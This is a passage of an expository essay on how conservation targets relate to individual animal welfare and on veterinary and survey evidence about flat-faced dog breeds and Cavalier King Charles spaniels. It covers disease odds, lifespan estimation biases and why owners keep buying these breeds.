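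Occupied range is an even cruder measure, because a square on the map counts as occupied if the species lives there, whatever condition the animals are in.

### When the same target protects the animals

A population target can also be very good for individuals, especially when there are few of them. Soulé makes an exception to his rule about the fledgling when a sick or injured animal belongs to a very small population and may later add to the gene pool, because rescuing it then serves conservation. A vet might spend weeks treating one rare crane when a crane of a common species would get no help.

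Welfare also affects whether a population recovers. Capozzelli, Hecht and Halsey point out in *What is the value of wild animal welfare for restoration ecology?* that stress can impair an animal's immune system, survival and breeding. They describe research on albatrosses in which young birds were more likely to die than adults because they were worse at finding food and navigating. That difference explained the forecasts for the population's recovery, so researchers had to learn how individual birds were coping to predict the population's size. Two of the three authors worked for Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that advocates for wild animals' welfare, and the paper is more an argument for cooperation than a measurement of how often the aims of welfare and conservation coincide. According to the summary of *Animal Welfare, Animal Rights, and Conservation Translocations* (2022), a book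 chapter about moving animals for conservation, healthy individuals make for healthy populations, but the two aims sometimes conflict and force trade-offs.

Conservation that aims for a population target helps individual animals only as far as the target requires. An animal adds nothing to the gene pool if it is past breeding age or its genes are already common. A fawn that starves does not lower the count if another survives in its place. Protection for individuals therefore tends to weaken as the species recovers, when there are more animals to suffer.

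Capozzelli and colleagues suggest judging a restored site partly by the quality of life it offers animals. They would estimate a harm by considering its cause, how long it lasts, how many animals it affects and how much those animals can suffer. Such an assessment would immediately distinguish the two deer reserves, but it would cost far more than a spring count, and somebody would have to decide how to compare a beetle's welfare with a deer's.

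### Compassionate conservation

Some conservationists reject Soulé's separation. In 2018 Arian Wallach and colleagues argued in *Conservation Biology* for "compassionate conservation", whose principles include first doing no harm and valuing individual animals for themselves. They object to killing some animals to save another species. Driscoll and Watson's 2019 reply accused the movement of "science denialism" in its title. Critics often argue that sparing individuals can lead to more animal deaths, especially where people have introduced a predator.

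An invented example shows how far that criticism goes. Suppose 20 foxes reach an island where seabirds nest, and each fox kills 100 chicks a year. Shooting the foxes would save up to 2,000 chicks in the next season. If 60% of those chicks would have died of hunger or illness anyway, it would save 800, or 40 for each fox. That is still a strong argument for shooting the foxes if the aim is fewer deaths.

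Over a longer period, counting deaths becomes misleading. Without foxes, the colony grows until it runs short of food or nesting sites. Once its size is stable again, deaths equal births, and a bigger colony hatches more chicks, so more birds may die each year than when the foxes were there. The birds may also live longer or better, but counting deaths doesn't show whether they do. If the foxes would have wiped out the species, its value gives the critics another reason to shoot them, separate from the number of lives saved.

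Wallach's side could accept these figures and still refuse to shoot the foxes, because a rule against doing harm covers what people do to animals, and it is the foxes that kill the chicks. The critics judge by what happens to all the animals. Evidence about islands will not resolve this disagreement, which is the same one people have about whether one may kill one person to save five.

Concern for individual animals does not automatically keep their numbers down, so it can also multiply poor lives. If people protect a herd from guns and predators without limiting births, then hunger or disease may control its numbers instead. Where contraception is practical, it could avoid both the killing and the crowding. But a compassionate conservationist who thinks only about the animals already alive may help produce a larger and hungrier population than a hunter who follows Leopold.

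### How many deer?

"Valuing a kind" can mean caring about a species, about what its members do in an ecosystem, or about leaving nature alone. These aims require different numbers of animals. Imagine a fenced valley with enough food to keep about 2,000 deer alive through an average winter. The figures below are invented, and the last row is for comparison.

| What people value | Number of deer they want | What they do if the herd outgrows its food |
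|---|---|---|
| Survival of the species | About 500, or none if secure herds exist elsewhere | Cull or move the surplus, or let it starve |
| An ecosystem function, such as keeping meadows open | About 800, enough to graze the meadows without eating every seedling | Cull, since overgrazing defeats the purpose |
| Naturalness | No set number: the herd may pass 2,000 after mild winters and crash after hard ones | Nothing |
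| Welfare of the deer | As many as can get through a hard winter in good condition, perhaps 1,200 | Feed them, limit births or shoot early |

The welfare row depends on ethics as well as ecology. Someone who holds the total view might accept more than 1,200 deer if the extra lives were still worth living, though this is often very hard to judge for wild animals.

People who value the species want more deer only up to a fairly low number. Beyond that, extra animals are at best a reserve against bad luck. People who value what deer do for the ecosystem also want only a limited number, and other animals may be able to fill the same role. If cattle would graze the meadows as well as deer do, this aim gives no reason to have deer at all. Either aim can justify a large increase from a handful of survivors, but not filling the valley with deer.

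If the aim is naturalness, only hunger, disease and predators limit the number of animals. People who value naturalness do not set out to have a large herd, but they have a reason to refuse feeding, contraception and culling as remedies for overcrowding, since all three interfere with nature. This makes naturalness the aim most likely to result in many poor lives that nobody tries to improve. The Dutch reserve Oostvaardersplassen became the best-known test of this aim. But the same aim can also favour fewer animals. Rolston sees no duty to save a species from an extinction that people did not cause, so a natural valley might have no deer.

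Soulé also wanted natural communities to persist with little or no human help, but he thought this was unrealistic for the foreseeable future. Most reserves are too small for large predators, and crowding inside them can spread disease to every animal. Managers may hold several of these aims at once and defend the results of one by appealing to another. If the herd in the valley reaches 2,000 and begins to starve, its managers cannot justify the numbers by saying they are saving the species, because 500 deer would be enough to save it.

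## What veterinary records show about the lives of popular breeds

The scores in the breeder's choice between dogs at +2 and dogs at +6 were invented, and nobody has scored the lifetime welfare of real dogs in that way. The best large-scale evidence about how pet dogs fare is in vets' notes from appointments. The Royal Veterinary College in London collects these notes, without the owners' names, from hundreds of British practices in a programme called VetCompass. Its researchers have used them to compare the diseases and lifespans of different breeds, which helps show whether fashions for certain dogs have produced many poor lives.

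### How a flat face causes disease

Breeders made brachycephalic (flat-faced) dogs by selecting for shorter skulls, but the soft tissue inside did not shrink to match. Morel, Malineau and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritization of Appearance over Health and Temperament Is Detrimental to the Welfare*, describe the resulting narrow nostrils, oversized turbinates (the scrolls of bone and tissue inside the nose) and soft palate too long for the throat. These obstruct breathing and cause brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS). Affected dogs breathe noisily, run short of breath and cope badly with exercise. Low oxygen can make them collapse and sometimes kills them.

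Small differences in the width of a dog's airway can greatly affect how hard it is to breathe. When air flows smoothly through a round tube, the resistance is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the radius, so a tube 20% narrower has about 2.4 times the resistance. A dog's nose is not a smooth tube, so this is only a rough guide. Narrow airways are a bigger problem in hot weather, because dogs hardly sweat and cool themselves mainly by panting, which evaporates water from the tongue and airways. A flat-faced dog has to work harder to move the same amount of air, and that work produces more heat.

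The short skull also has shallow eye sockets, so the eyes bulge and the lids protect them poorly. The surface of the eye can dry out or develop a corneal ulcer, which is painful and can lead to the loss of the eye. O'Neill, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *French Bulldogs differ to other dogs in the UK*, cite earlier work in which dogs with skin folds over the nose had nearly five times the odds of an ulcer. Dogs whose muzzle was less than half as long as the rest of the skull had 20 times the odds. A French bulldog's muzzle averages about a fifth of the length of the rest of its skull.

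Skin folds rub together and trap moisture, which inflames the skin. The inflammation ranges from a mild, smelly rash to deep ulcers, and many dogs have it for much of their lives. Giving birth is risky too, because the puppies have large heads, as Palmer mentions of bulldogs.

Morel and colleagues, who all work for the pet-food company Royal Canin, blame exaggerated versions of these breeds, not the breeds themselves. However, *The prevalence of aberrant turbinates and nasal septum deviation* describes scans of 45 French bulldogs, all but one of which had misplaced turbinates, a bent septum or both. Dogs that get scans may not be typical, and these defects do not always obstruct breathing, but the result suggests that most French bulldogs have abnormal noses.

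People have known about some of these problems for over a century. Around 1900, bulldog enthusiasts complained of nostrils so pinched that it would be a "hard job to pass a toothpick", and of "a sadly shortened duration of life" (quoted in O'Neill, Skipper and colleagues, 2019, *Disorders of Bulldogs under primary veterinary care in the UK in 2013*).

### French bulldogs and pugs

O'Neill and colleagues randomly sampled 2,781 French bulldogs and 21,850 other dogs from the 905,544 dogs under the care of VetCompass practices in 2016. They read the notes and listed every disorder each dog had that year, leaving out routine visits such as vaccinations. They then compared the two groups on 43 disorders, combining the 30 most common in French bulldogs with the 30 most common in other dogs. French bulldogs had higher odds of 20 disorders and lower odds of 11, with no clear difference for the other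 12.

The odds of a disorder are the number of dogs with it divided by the number without it. Vets recorded BOAS in 153 of the French bulldogs and not in the other 2,628, which gives odds of about 0.058. Among the other dogs the numbers were 44 and 21,806, which gives odds of about 0.002. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 29. This raw figure could mislead because the French bulldogs were younger, with a median age of about 18 months compared with four and a half years for the other dogs. O'Neill and colleagues therefore adjusted for age, sex, neutering, relative body weight, insurance and the group of practices, and got a ratio of 30.9.

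*Health of Pug dogs in the UK* (O'Neill, Sahota and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same method to compare 4,308 pugs with 21,835 other dogs. Pugs had higher odds of 23 of 40 disorders and lower odds of seven. The table gives the share of each breed with a recorded diagnosis in 2016 and the adjusted odds ratio against other dogs.

| Diagnosis | French bulldogs | Odds ratio | Pugs | Odds ratio |
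|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOAS | 5.5% | 30.9 | 6.6% | 53.9 |
| Narrowed nostrils | 1.8% | 42.1 | 2.7% | 51.3 |
| Inflamed skin folds | 2.2% | 11.2 | 2.3% | 11.0 |
| Difficult birth | 1.3% | 9.1 | Not compared | Not compared |
| Corneal ulcer | 1.6% | 4.4 | 6.8% | 13.0 |
| Obesity | 1.3% | 0.30 | 17.4% | 3.9 |
| Lameness | 0.6% | 0.26 | 1.6% | 0.66 |
| Aggression | 1.1% | 0.64 | 0.6% | 0.31 |
| Any disorder | 63.4% | 0.89 | 73.4% | 1.86 |

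The figure for difficult births looks small partly because it is a share of all the French bulldogs, including the males and the females that never had puppies.

A tally of 20 disorders against 11 is a crude measure of health because it counts an overgrown nail the same as a blocked airway. Testing 43 disorders at the usual 5% threshold would also produce about two false differences even if the breeds were equally healthy. But chance cannot explain odds ratios of 10 or 40, and the largest ratios are mostly for disorders that result from the dog's shape.

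Surprisingly, the last row shows that French bulldogs were slightly less likely than other dogs to have any disorder on record. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that owners of other breeds may be better at noticing illness. In one study they cite, 60% of people whose French bulldogs had BOAS did not recognise the signs. O'Neill and colleagues think that both owners and vets grossly underestimate how common it is. In their bulldog study, vets had marked a condition as "normal for the breed" in the 2013 notes of 50 out of 1,621 bulldogs.

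Unnoticed disease is probably not the whole explanation, though. Pug owners presumably get used to snoring too, but pugs had much higher odds of a diagnosis than other dogs. French bulldogs may really have fewer of some everyday problems. For example, they had about a third of the odds of gum disease, even after the adjustment for age. They also had 0.09 times the odds of "undesirable behaviour", although that depends on what an owner will put up with.

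Popular breeds differ in their health. In VetCompass studies of similar design, Labradors had higher odds than other dogs of 12 out of 35 common disorders and lower odds of seven. Staffordshire bull terriers had higher odds of four out of 36 and lower odds of five. Both breeds are among the most common in Britain, so a popular breed is not necessarily an unhealthy one.

Flat-faced breeds also differ among themselves, so an average for all of them understates how badly the most extreme breeds do. O'Neill, Pegram and colleagues (2020), in *Unravelling the health status of brachycephalic dogs in the UK*, compared 4,169 flat-faced dogs of 34 breeds with 18,079 other dogs. The flat-faced dogs had higher odds of eight out of 30 disorders, including 8.4 times the odds of a corneal ulcer, and lower odds of two. But their odds of having any upper airway disorder were only 1.6 times those of other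 dogs, compared with 3.8 times for French bulldogs and 6.0 times for pugs in the separate studies. French bulldogs and pugs together made up less than 20% of the flat-faced group, while Chihuahuas and shih-tzus made up over 40%.

This study also shows how much age matters. Before adjustment for age and other differences, the flat-faced dogs seemed to be at lower risk of nine disorders, but after adjustment the number fell to two. This was partly because they were younger and had not yet reached the age at which dogs get arthritis and tumours.

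### Cavalier King Charles spaniels

Breeding can cause serious disease without blocking the airway. Cavaliers have fairly short faces, but they are best known for a spinal cord disease and a heart disease.

In nearly all Cavalier King Charles spaniels, the back of the skull is too small for the brain. The crowding disturbs the flow of fluid around the brain and spinal cord, and fluid-filled cavities may form inside the cord, a condition called syringomyelia that can be very painful. It is partly linked to fashions in looks, because Morel and colleagues report that a flatter face and a more domed head increase a Cavalier's risk.

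Limpens, Smits and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of MRI-based screening and selection on the prevalence of syringomyelia*, examined scans of 2,125 Cavaliers, mostly Dutch and Danish, whose owners were considering breeding from them. They found cavities in the spinal cord in 28% of dogs aged one to three, 50% of those aged three to five, and 51% of those over five. An earlier study of 555 dogs, which they cite, found cavities in 70% of Cavaliers aged six or more, though no owner had reported symptoms.

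Limpens and colleagues counted Cavaliers with any visible cavity, so these percentages are not the share of dogs in pain. Only 14% of all the dogs had a cavity wider than two millimetres, a common threshold for diagnosis. In an earlier report on Dutch screening, *Twelve years of chiari-like malformation and syringomyelia scanning*, owners said that 608 dogs had no symptoms and 11 did. There was no information for another 400. People seldom plan to breed from an obviously ill dog, so the screened dogs probably had fewer symptoms than Cavaliers in general.

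Practice records give a much lower figure. According to vnonline's *Syringomyelia affects 'one in 60' Cavaliers* (2016), researchers at the Royal Veterinary College found the condition in about 1.7% of Cavaliers, and 72% of the affected dogs had pain on record. They often yelped or screamed when picked up or touched on the neck. The true share of Cavaliers that suffer from syringomyelia is probably between the scan and practice figures. A more precise estimate is hard to make because dogs cannot report symptoms such as headaches. Rusbridge, McFadyen and Knowler, who studied 130 Cavaliers with pain or other symptoms from these defects, call the diagnosis "challenging".

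The heart disease causes the mitral valve, between the two chambers on the left side of the heart, to degenerate and leak. A vet can hear the leak as a murmur, and the heart may eventually fail. Lundin and Kvart (2010), in *Evaluation of the Swedish breeding program for cavalier King Charles spaniels*, found murmurs in 53% of 150 six-year-olds. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Findings in an Aged Population* reports that ultrasound showed the disease in all 126 Cavaliers examined, which were over eight years old. But in 44% of them the heart was not enlarged, so a dog can have a faulty valve for years without reaching the advanced stages.

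Breeders have tried to reduce both diseases, with modest results. Sweden began a breeding programme against the heart disease in 2001, but murmurs were about as common among six-year-olds in 2009 (55%) as in 2007 (52%). In the Dutch and Danish scans, the share of dogs with spinal cavities fell from 38% of those born in 2010–2014 to 27% of those born in 2015–2019. This may overstate the improvement, because the later dogs were a few months younger when scanned and cavities become more common with age. Some breeders still use affected dogs. If both parents have cavities, the odds that a puppy will develop them are about three times as high as if neither does.

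### Why estimates of lifespan conflict

Teng, Brodbelt and colleagues (2022), in *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs*, put the life expectancy of French bulldogs in the UK at 4.5 years, the shortest of 18 breeds. McMillan, Bielby and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of companion dog breeds*, put the breed's median lifespan at 9.8 years. The gap comes mainly from how the two teams accounted for dogs that were still alive, since the breed's health cannot have improved that much in two years.

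Teng and colleagues used only dogs that had died. Their data covered 30,563 deaths between 2016 and 2020, including 232 French bulldogs. In their tables, life expectancy at birth is the average age at death. That works for a breed whose numbers have long been steady, but not for one whose numbers are rising quickly. Most dogs in such a breed are young, so most of the deaths are of young dogs. Those that will live to old age are still alive, so they are not in the data.

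A hypothetical breed shows how large the error can be. Suppose 10% of its puppies die at age two and the other 90% at age twelve, whatever year they are born. Their average lifespan is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 11 years. The dogs that die this year were born either two or twelve years ago.

| | Puppies born 12 years ago | Puppies born 2 years ago | Deaths this year at age 12 | Deaths this year at age 2 | Average age at death |
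|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady breed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 11.0 |
| Growing breed | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 100 | 6.7 |

Each puppy has the same prospects in both rows, but the average age at death is more than four years lower in the growing breed. The median falls from twelve to two because slightly more than half of the deaths in that breed are at age two.

*Right censored data ('cohort bias') in veterinary life span studies* (Urfer, 2008) calls this kind of error cohort bias. Teng and colleagues warned that it probably affected their figure for French bulldogs, since Kennel Club registrations of the breed rose about fourteenfold between 2011 and 2020. Dan O'Neill, one of Teng's co-authors, says in RCVS Knowledge's *How long will this dog live* that the method is "not quite as reliable" as following dogs from birth, but much easier to carry out. The error also affects the estimated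 risk of dying young. The life tables give French bulldogs a 13% chance of dying before their first birthday, against 1.7% for all dogs, but the 13% is a share of the French bulldogs that died, not of all French bulldog puppies.

An earlier VetCompass study, *Demography and disorders of the French Bulldog population under primary veterinary care* (O'Neill, Baral and colleagues, 2018), found an even lower figure, a median age at death of 3.6 years, based on fewer than 100 deaths. The French bulldogs in that study had a median age of only 1.3 years, and the researchers expected dogs in a stable population to live substantially longer.

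McMillan and colleagues combined records of 584,734 dogs from 18 organisations, including about 300,000 dogs with no recorded death. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the risk of dying at each age among the dogs known to have reached it. If dᵢ dogs die at age i out of nᵢ that reach it, the share surviving to age t is the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all ages up to t. A three-year-old that is still alive counts as a survivor up to three and then drops out of the calculation. For the growing breed above, 100 of the 1,000 dogs reaching age two die then, and all 90 dogs reaching twelve die at twelve, so the method would give the true average of 11 years.

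Part of the gap between the two studies arises because McMillan and colleagues report medians, which are usually higher than averages when some dogs die very young. But that cannot explain most of the difference in French bulldogs. The newer figures are about one year higher for border collies and Labradors, about four years higher for pugs and more than five years higher for French bulldogs. This is roughly what one would expect if growth in a breed's numbers distorts the older figures.

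The figure of 9.8 years may be somewhat too high. McMillan and colleagues assumed that some dogs were alive because nobody had reported their deaths, and any mistakes would make the breed seem longer-lived. Both studies also miss many puppies that die before an owner registers them. Still, 9.8 years is a much better estimate than 4.5, and it is short for a small dog, given that the median for all dogs was 12.5. At any given age, a French bulldog's risk of dying was about 2.2 times that of a crossbred dog.

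Among purebred dogs, flat-faced ones had a median lifespan of 11.2 years, compared with 12.8 for those with medium-length skulls. But purebred dogs overall slightly outlived crossbreds, by 12.7 years to 12.0, so the figures do not support a general claim that pedigree dogs die young. *Yorkshire Terriers under primary veterinary care in the UK* gives a median age at death of 13.6 years for Yorkshire terriers, a popular and long-lived breed.

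### From diagnoses to welfare

A diagnosis shows little about how a dog feels. One dog with BOAS may snore and otherwise enjoy life, while another wakes up struggling for air, and each counts as one case. The VetCompass comparisons cover a single year and do not measure how severe a disorder was or how long it lasted. A dog with mild symptoms may never see a vet about them. Vets also have no reason to record the good things in a dog's life, such as play, food and company, though these matter just as much to whether the life is worth living.

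Lifespan is also an imperfect guide to welfare. Vets put many dogs down, so age at death partly reflects owners' decisions. An owner who ends a dog's life early to spare it pain lowers the breed's average lifespan but may prevent much suffering.

A few researchers have tried to measure welfare more directly. *Chiari-like Malformation (CM) and Syringomyelia (SM)*, a page on a Cavalier health website, summarises a December 2025 study by Allie Sherman and colleagues in Virginia. They asked the owners of 68 Cavaliers about nerve pain, quality of life and sleep, including whether the dogs cried out at night or slept with their heads in odd positions. They expected dogs in pain to sleep more restlessly, and restless dogs to have a poorer quality of life. According to the summary, chronic pain and sleep disorders may be common in the breed. These questions get closer to a dog's experience than a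 list of diagnoses does, but 68 dogs are too few to show how common these problems are, and the answers depend on what owners notice.

Teng and colleagues describe another approach, the welfare-adjusted life year, which adds the years a dog spends with a disease, weighted by severity, to the years of life it loses by dying early. Suppose a dog has BOAS from age two until it dies at ten, and would otherwise have lived to twelve. If the disease reduces its welfare by 30%, the loss is 8 × 0.3 + 2 = 4.4 years. The 30% is an assumption, and in practice somebody has to estimate the figure for each disease.

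Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure how far a dog's life falls short of a healthy one, not whether its good experiences outweigh its bad ones. No study has shown that the typical French bulldog, pug or Cavalier has a life not worth living. There is good evidence that French bulldogs and pugs score lower than the average dog on the scale from the breeder's example, but nobody knows whether they are at +2, +5 or −1. The lower score is enough to show harm where pugs have replaced healthier dogs, but we cannot tell from veterinary records whether any extra dogs have lives above zero.

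## Registrations and owner surveys: why numbers rose despite disease

While vets were recording these diseases, the French bulldog went from a fairly uncommon breed in Britain to one of the most popular. O'Neill and colleagues report that breeders registered 1,521 French bulldogs in 2009 and 33,661 in 2019 with the Kennel Club, Britain's main registry of pedigree dogs. Registrations peaked at 54,074 in 2021, according to The Kennel Club's *Comparative Tables of Registrations for the Years 2015*, and then fell steeply. Demand rose even though evidence about the breed's health was becoming easier to find. Surveys of owners suggest several reasons for this, and help to show whether the people who made these dogs numerous cared about the dogs' interests or only liked having them around.

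### The rise in numbers

Registrations grew about 36-fold, from 1,521 in 2009 to 54,074 in 2021. This is a compound growth rate of about 35% a year, with registrations doubling roughly every two years and four months. The growth was uneven. Registrations rose by 47% in 2016 and 44% in 2017, fell by 8% in 2019, and rose by 17% in 2020 and 38% in 2021.

The last jump was partly due to a general boom in puppy sales during the pandemic lockdowns, which Vet Times (2021) describes. Registrations of the other breeds in the French bulldog's Kennel Club group, which include poodles, Dalmatians and about two dozen more, rose by 32% in 2021. According to DogWellNet's *The KC UK new registration stats for 2021*, French bulldogs, bulldogs and pugs together made up 22.7% of new registrations in 2020 and 21.1% in the first three quarters of 2021. More people wanted a dog in the peak year, but a slightly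 smaller share of them chose one of these three breeds.

Between 2015 and 2019, by contrast, yearly registrations of French bulldogs rose by about 19,000, while the total for the other breeds in the group fell only slightly, from 29,631 to 29,140. The additional French bulldogs may have added to the total number of dogs, or their buyers could have switched from breeds in other groups, such as Labradors, or from crossbreeds, which these tables leave out.

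Registration with the Kennel Club is also voluntary, so a rise could mean that breeders registered a larger share of their puppies, and a real increase could go unrecorded. In Denmark, the kennel club's records miss most new French bulldogs. Danish law requires owners to enter every dog in a national registry, which gained 1,531 French bulldogs in 2024. Proschowsky, Springer and colleagues (2025) report in *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners* that only 165 of these, or 11%, had a Danish Kennel Club pedigree, and that the share of French bulldogs bred outside the club grew as the breed became popular. If the same happened in Britain, Kennel Club registrations understate the breed's growth there.

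Records from British vets confirm that the increase was real. The Royal Veterinary College's *VetCompass reveals scale of bracycephalic crisis at London Vet Show* reports that flat-faced breeds rose from 5% of puppies born in 2004 to 15% of those born in 2016, based on birth data for 1.8 million dogs. But a share cannot show whether the total number of dogs went up, which multiplication in Tomasik's sense requires. If British breeders produced 100 puppies in both years, ten flat-faced puppies replaced ten others. If they instead produced 95 puppies of other breeds in both years, the number of flat-faced ones must have risen from 5 to about 17, adding 12 dogs.

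In Australia, flat-faced dogs seem to have replaced others, at least among registered dogs. Teng, McGreevy and colleagues (2016), in *Trends in popularity of some morphological traits of purebred dogs in Australia*, found that total registrations fell from 95,792 in 1986 to 66,902 in 2013. Over the same period, the average cephalic index (skull width as a percentage of skull length) rose from 57.7 to 62.9 because buyers moved towards breeds with shorter heads.

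The French bulldog also rose in the United States, from 14th place in 2012 to first in 2022, and its registrations grew by more than 1,000%, according to the American Kennel Club's *Most Popular Dog Breeds 2022*. That is an average of at least 27% a year. The breed was still first in 2024.

### Fashion and inherited disease

A breed can gain popularity very quickly and lose it just as fast. American breeders registered about 2,500 Irish setters in 1961, more than 60,000 in 1974 and about 3,000 in 1986. The breed's merits are unlikely to have changed that much in 25 years.

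Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues (2013), in *Fashion vs. Function in Cultural Evolution*, tested whether breeds with better qualities become more popular. They used American Kennel Club registrations of more than 50 million dogs from about 150 breeds between 1926 and 2005. Their data on behaviour came from a questionnaire that scored 8,645 dogs of 80 breeds on 14 scales, such as trainability, fear of strangers and aggression towards the owner. They compared each scale with four measures of popularity: total registrations, how much registrations varied from year to year, how fast they rose before a peak, and how fast they fell after it. Only two of the 56 correlations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Popularity was also unrelated to lifespan in the 67 breeds with data.

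Ghirlanda and colleagues conclude that fashion has mattered more than function. They inferred this partly by elimination, since they did not measure the dogs' appearance, so they could not distinguish a lasting preference for flat faces from a fashion. Their data also end before most of the French bulldog's rise. The Australian trend looks less like a fad, because the average head shape changed gradually over 28 years. Teng, McGreevy and colleagues consider one explanation, the "baby schema", which is the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's term for features such as a round head, big eyes and a small nose that make adults want to care for an infant. Flat-faced dogs have these features all their lives.

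Health was the only quality that correlated with popularity, and more popular breeds had more inherited disorders. Ghirlanda and colleagues took each breed's disorder count from earlier reviews of published sources and online databases. The reviews covered the 50 most popular British breeds, 43 of which also appeared in the American data. The number of disorders per breed ranged from 10 to 77.

This correlation does not show that popularity makes breeds sick or that buyers prefer sick breeds. Breeders trying to meet a surge in demand may take less care over which dogs they mate. A feature that attracts buyers may itself cause disease, as a flat face does. But researchers may also have found more disorders in popular breeds because they had more dogs to study.

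An invented example shows that this last effect could be large. Suppose two breeds each carry 50 inherited disorders, each disorder affects one dog in 10,000, and a disorder enters the literature as soon as a vet sees one case. In a breed with 100,000 dogs, vets would expect to see ten cases of each disorder and list practically all 50. In a breed with 2,000 dogs, each disorder has only an 18% chance of appearing, so vets would list about nine. The popular breed would seem to have more than five times as many disorders, even though dogs of both breeds are equally likely to be ill.

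The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether fashion harms dogs. The comparisons of French bulldogs and pugs with other dogs under veterinary care are much better evidence, because they measure how many dogs are ill rather than how many diseases a breed can have.

Ghirlanda and colleagues also found that breeds with more listed disorders tended to lose popularity between 1996 and 2005, a small sign that buyers respond to disease. The number of disorders explained about 10% of the variation between breeds. The later boom in French bulldogs shows that this tendency was easy to overcome.

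### What owners report

The most representative survey of owners comes from Denmark, where a compulsory registry lets researchers draw names at random. For *Why do people buy dogs with potential welfare problems* (2017), Sandøe, Kondrup and colleagues invited 750 owners of each of four small breeds. They chose French bulldogs and Chihuahuas for their extreme bodies, Cavalier King Charles spaniels for their inherited diseases, and Cairn terriers as a healthier comparison. About 35% of the owners they could reach replied. The final sample of 846 left out owners whose dogs had died, who made up 7% of the French bulldog owners and 2–3% of the others. Some of the worst experiences with French bulldogs may therefore be missing.

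French bulldog owners reported an average of 0.66 frequent health or behaviour problems per dog, more than twice the 0.30 reported by Cairn terrier owners. They were also more attached to their dogs, averaging 65.1 on a scale from 0 to 92, compared with 60.5 for Cairn terrier owners. Sixty-two percent of French bulldog owners strongly agreed that they would do almost anything to take care of their dog, compared with 43% of Cairn terrier owners.

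Cavalier and Chihuahua owners whose dogs had more problems were more attached to their dogs. Sandøe and colleagues suggest that looking after a dog may strengthen the bond, though devoted owners may also notice more problems. The evidence for a link between problems and attachment is weak. When the researchers analysed all four breeds together, each additional problem was associated with less than one extra point of attachment, which was not statistically significant.

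Health problems did discourage some French bulldog owners from choosing the breed again. The estimated chance that an owner would "for sure" choose another French bulldog was 31% if the dog had no frequent problems, 20% if it had one and 12% if it had two. Each problem cut the odds by almost half. There was no clear effect in the other three breeds. But 62% of French bulldog owners reported no frequent problems, so most were not discouraged in this way.

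A larger survey found much greater loyalty. Packer, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Come for the looks, stay for the personality*, questioned 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs, 72% of them in the UK. Of these owners, 93.0% would own the breed again and 65.5% would recommend it to a first-time dog owner. Each breathing-related problem that owners had noticed reduced the odds of wanting the breed again by 46%, similar to the effect in Denmark. But because loyalty was so high to begin with, a large majority would still want the breed after a reduction of that size. If 93% of owners who had noticed no such problems would choose the breed again, so would about 88% of those who had noticed one and 80% of those who had noticed two.

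Proschowsky and colleagues surveyed 452 Danish owners of French bulldogs in 2023. Of the 370 who planned to get another dog, 81% were likely or very likely to choose another French bulldog. The table compares the three results.

| Survey | Owners | How researchers found them | Would choose the breed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandøe and colleagues | 185 with French bulldogs | Random draw from the national registry | 29% "for sure", 28% "maybe" |
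| Packer and colleagues | 2,168 with pugs, French bulldogs or bulldogs | Online forums and social media | 93% |
| Proschowsky and colleagues | 370 with French bulldogs who planned another dog | Facebook | 81% likely or very likely |

Much of the gap between the two online surveys and the random sample comes from the questions. The random sample included people who had no plans for another dog or did not know whether they would get one. Among the French bulldog owners in that sample who planned to get another dog, 85% said they would definitely or maybe choose the same breed, which is close to the Facebook result. Self-selection may explain some of the remaining difference, since people who join a Facebook group about French bulldogs are probably fonder of the breed than other owners. The comparable figure for Cairn terriers, a healthy breed, was 81%, so loyalty to a breed is not peculiar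 to owners of flat-faced dogs.

Self-selection is a bigger problem for estimates of how many dogs are ill, because owners may join a group to get help with a sick dog or avoid a survey that seems critical of their breed. The dogs in the British survey were also young, with a median age of just over two, so many owners had not yet seen how their dogs would age.

### Why people buy them anyway

Ignorance of the diseases might explain why some people buy these dogs, but it cannot easily explain why people who have lived with one want another. The Brachycephalic Working Group, a British coalition concerned with the welfare of flat-faced dogs, argued in 2021 that most owners are unaware of many of the health problems. But in an Italian survey, *Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!* (Cannas, Palestrini and colleagues, 2025), 77.5% of 320 owners of French bulldogs, bulldogs and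 pugs said they had known about BOAS before they got their dog. These owners volunteered through social media and may have misremembered when they learned about it. They may also have known that the disorder exists without knowing how common or unpleasant it is. Some British owners were surprised by the size of their vet bills.

Owners may instead notice the signs of illness but regard them as normal for the breed. In the 2023 Danish survey, 134 owners said their dogs had breathing problems, and 40% of them had not consulted a vet about it, compared with fewer than 10% of owners whose dogs had allergies or spinal disease. The cost of surgery may have deterred some owners, but Proschowsky and colleagues think that owners also underestimate breathing problems because they are so common in French bulldogs. They mention a British study in which people understood BOAS better after being taught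 about it, but many still considered its signs normal.

First-time owners have no healthier dog to compare theirs with. In the British survey, their odds of wanting the same breed again were 2.45 times those of people who had owned dogs before. Some owners recommended their breed because it was lazy and needed little exercise. Packer and colleagues warn that a dog may seem lazy because it is in pain or cannot breathe well enough to run, in which case the owner is recommending the breed for a symptom.

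Many owners accept that the breed is unhealthy but make an exception for their own dog. In the Danish survey, 56% said that French bulldogs were less healthy than other breeds, while 64% thought their own dog was healthier than other French bulldogs. *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* (Packer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2019) reported similar answers from the 2,168 owners in the British survey. Only 6.8% thought their dog was less healthy than average for its breed, and 70.9% rated its health as very good or the best possible. Yet 19.9% of the dogs had already had surgery for a problem related to their body shape. Some of this optimism could be accurate, since most dogs can be healthier than the average if a minority are very ill. But that would not explain why so few owners whose dogs had needed surgery thought them less healthy than average.

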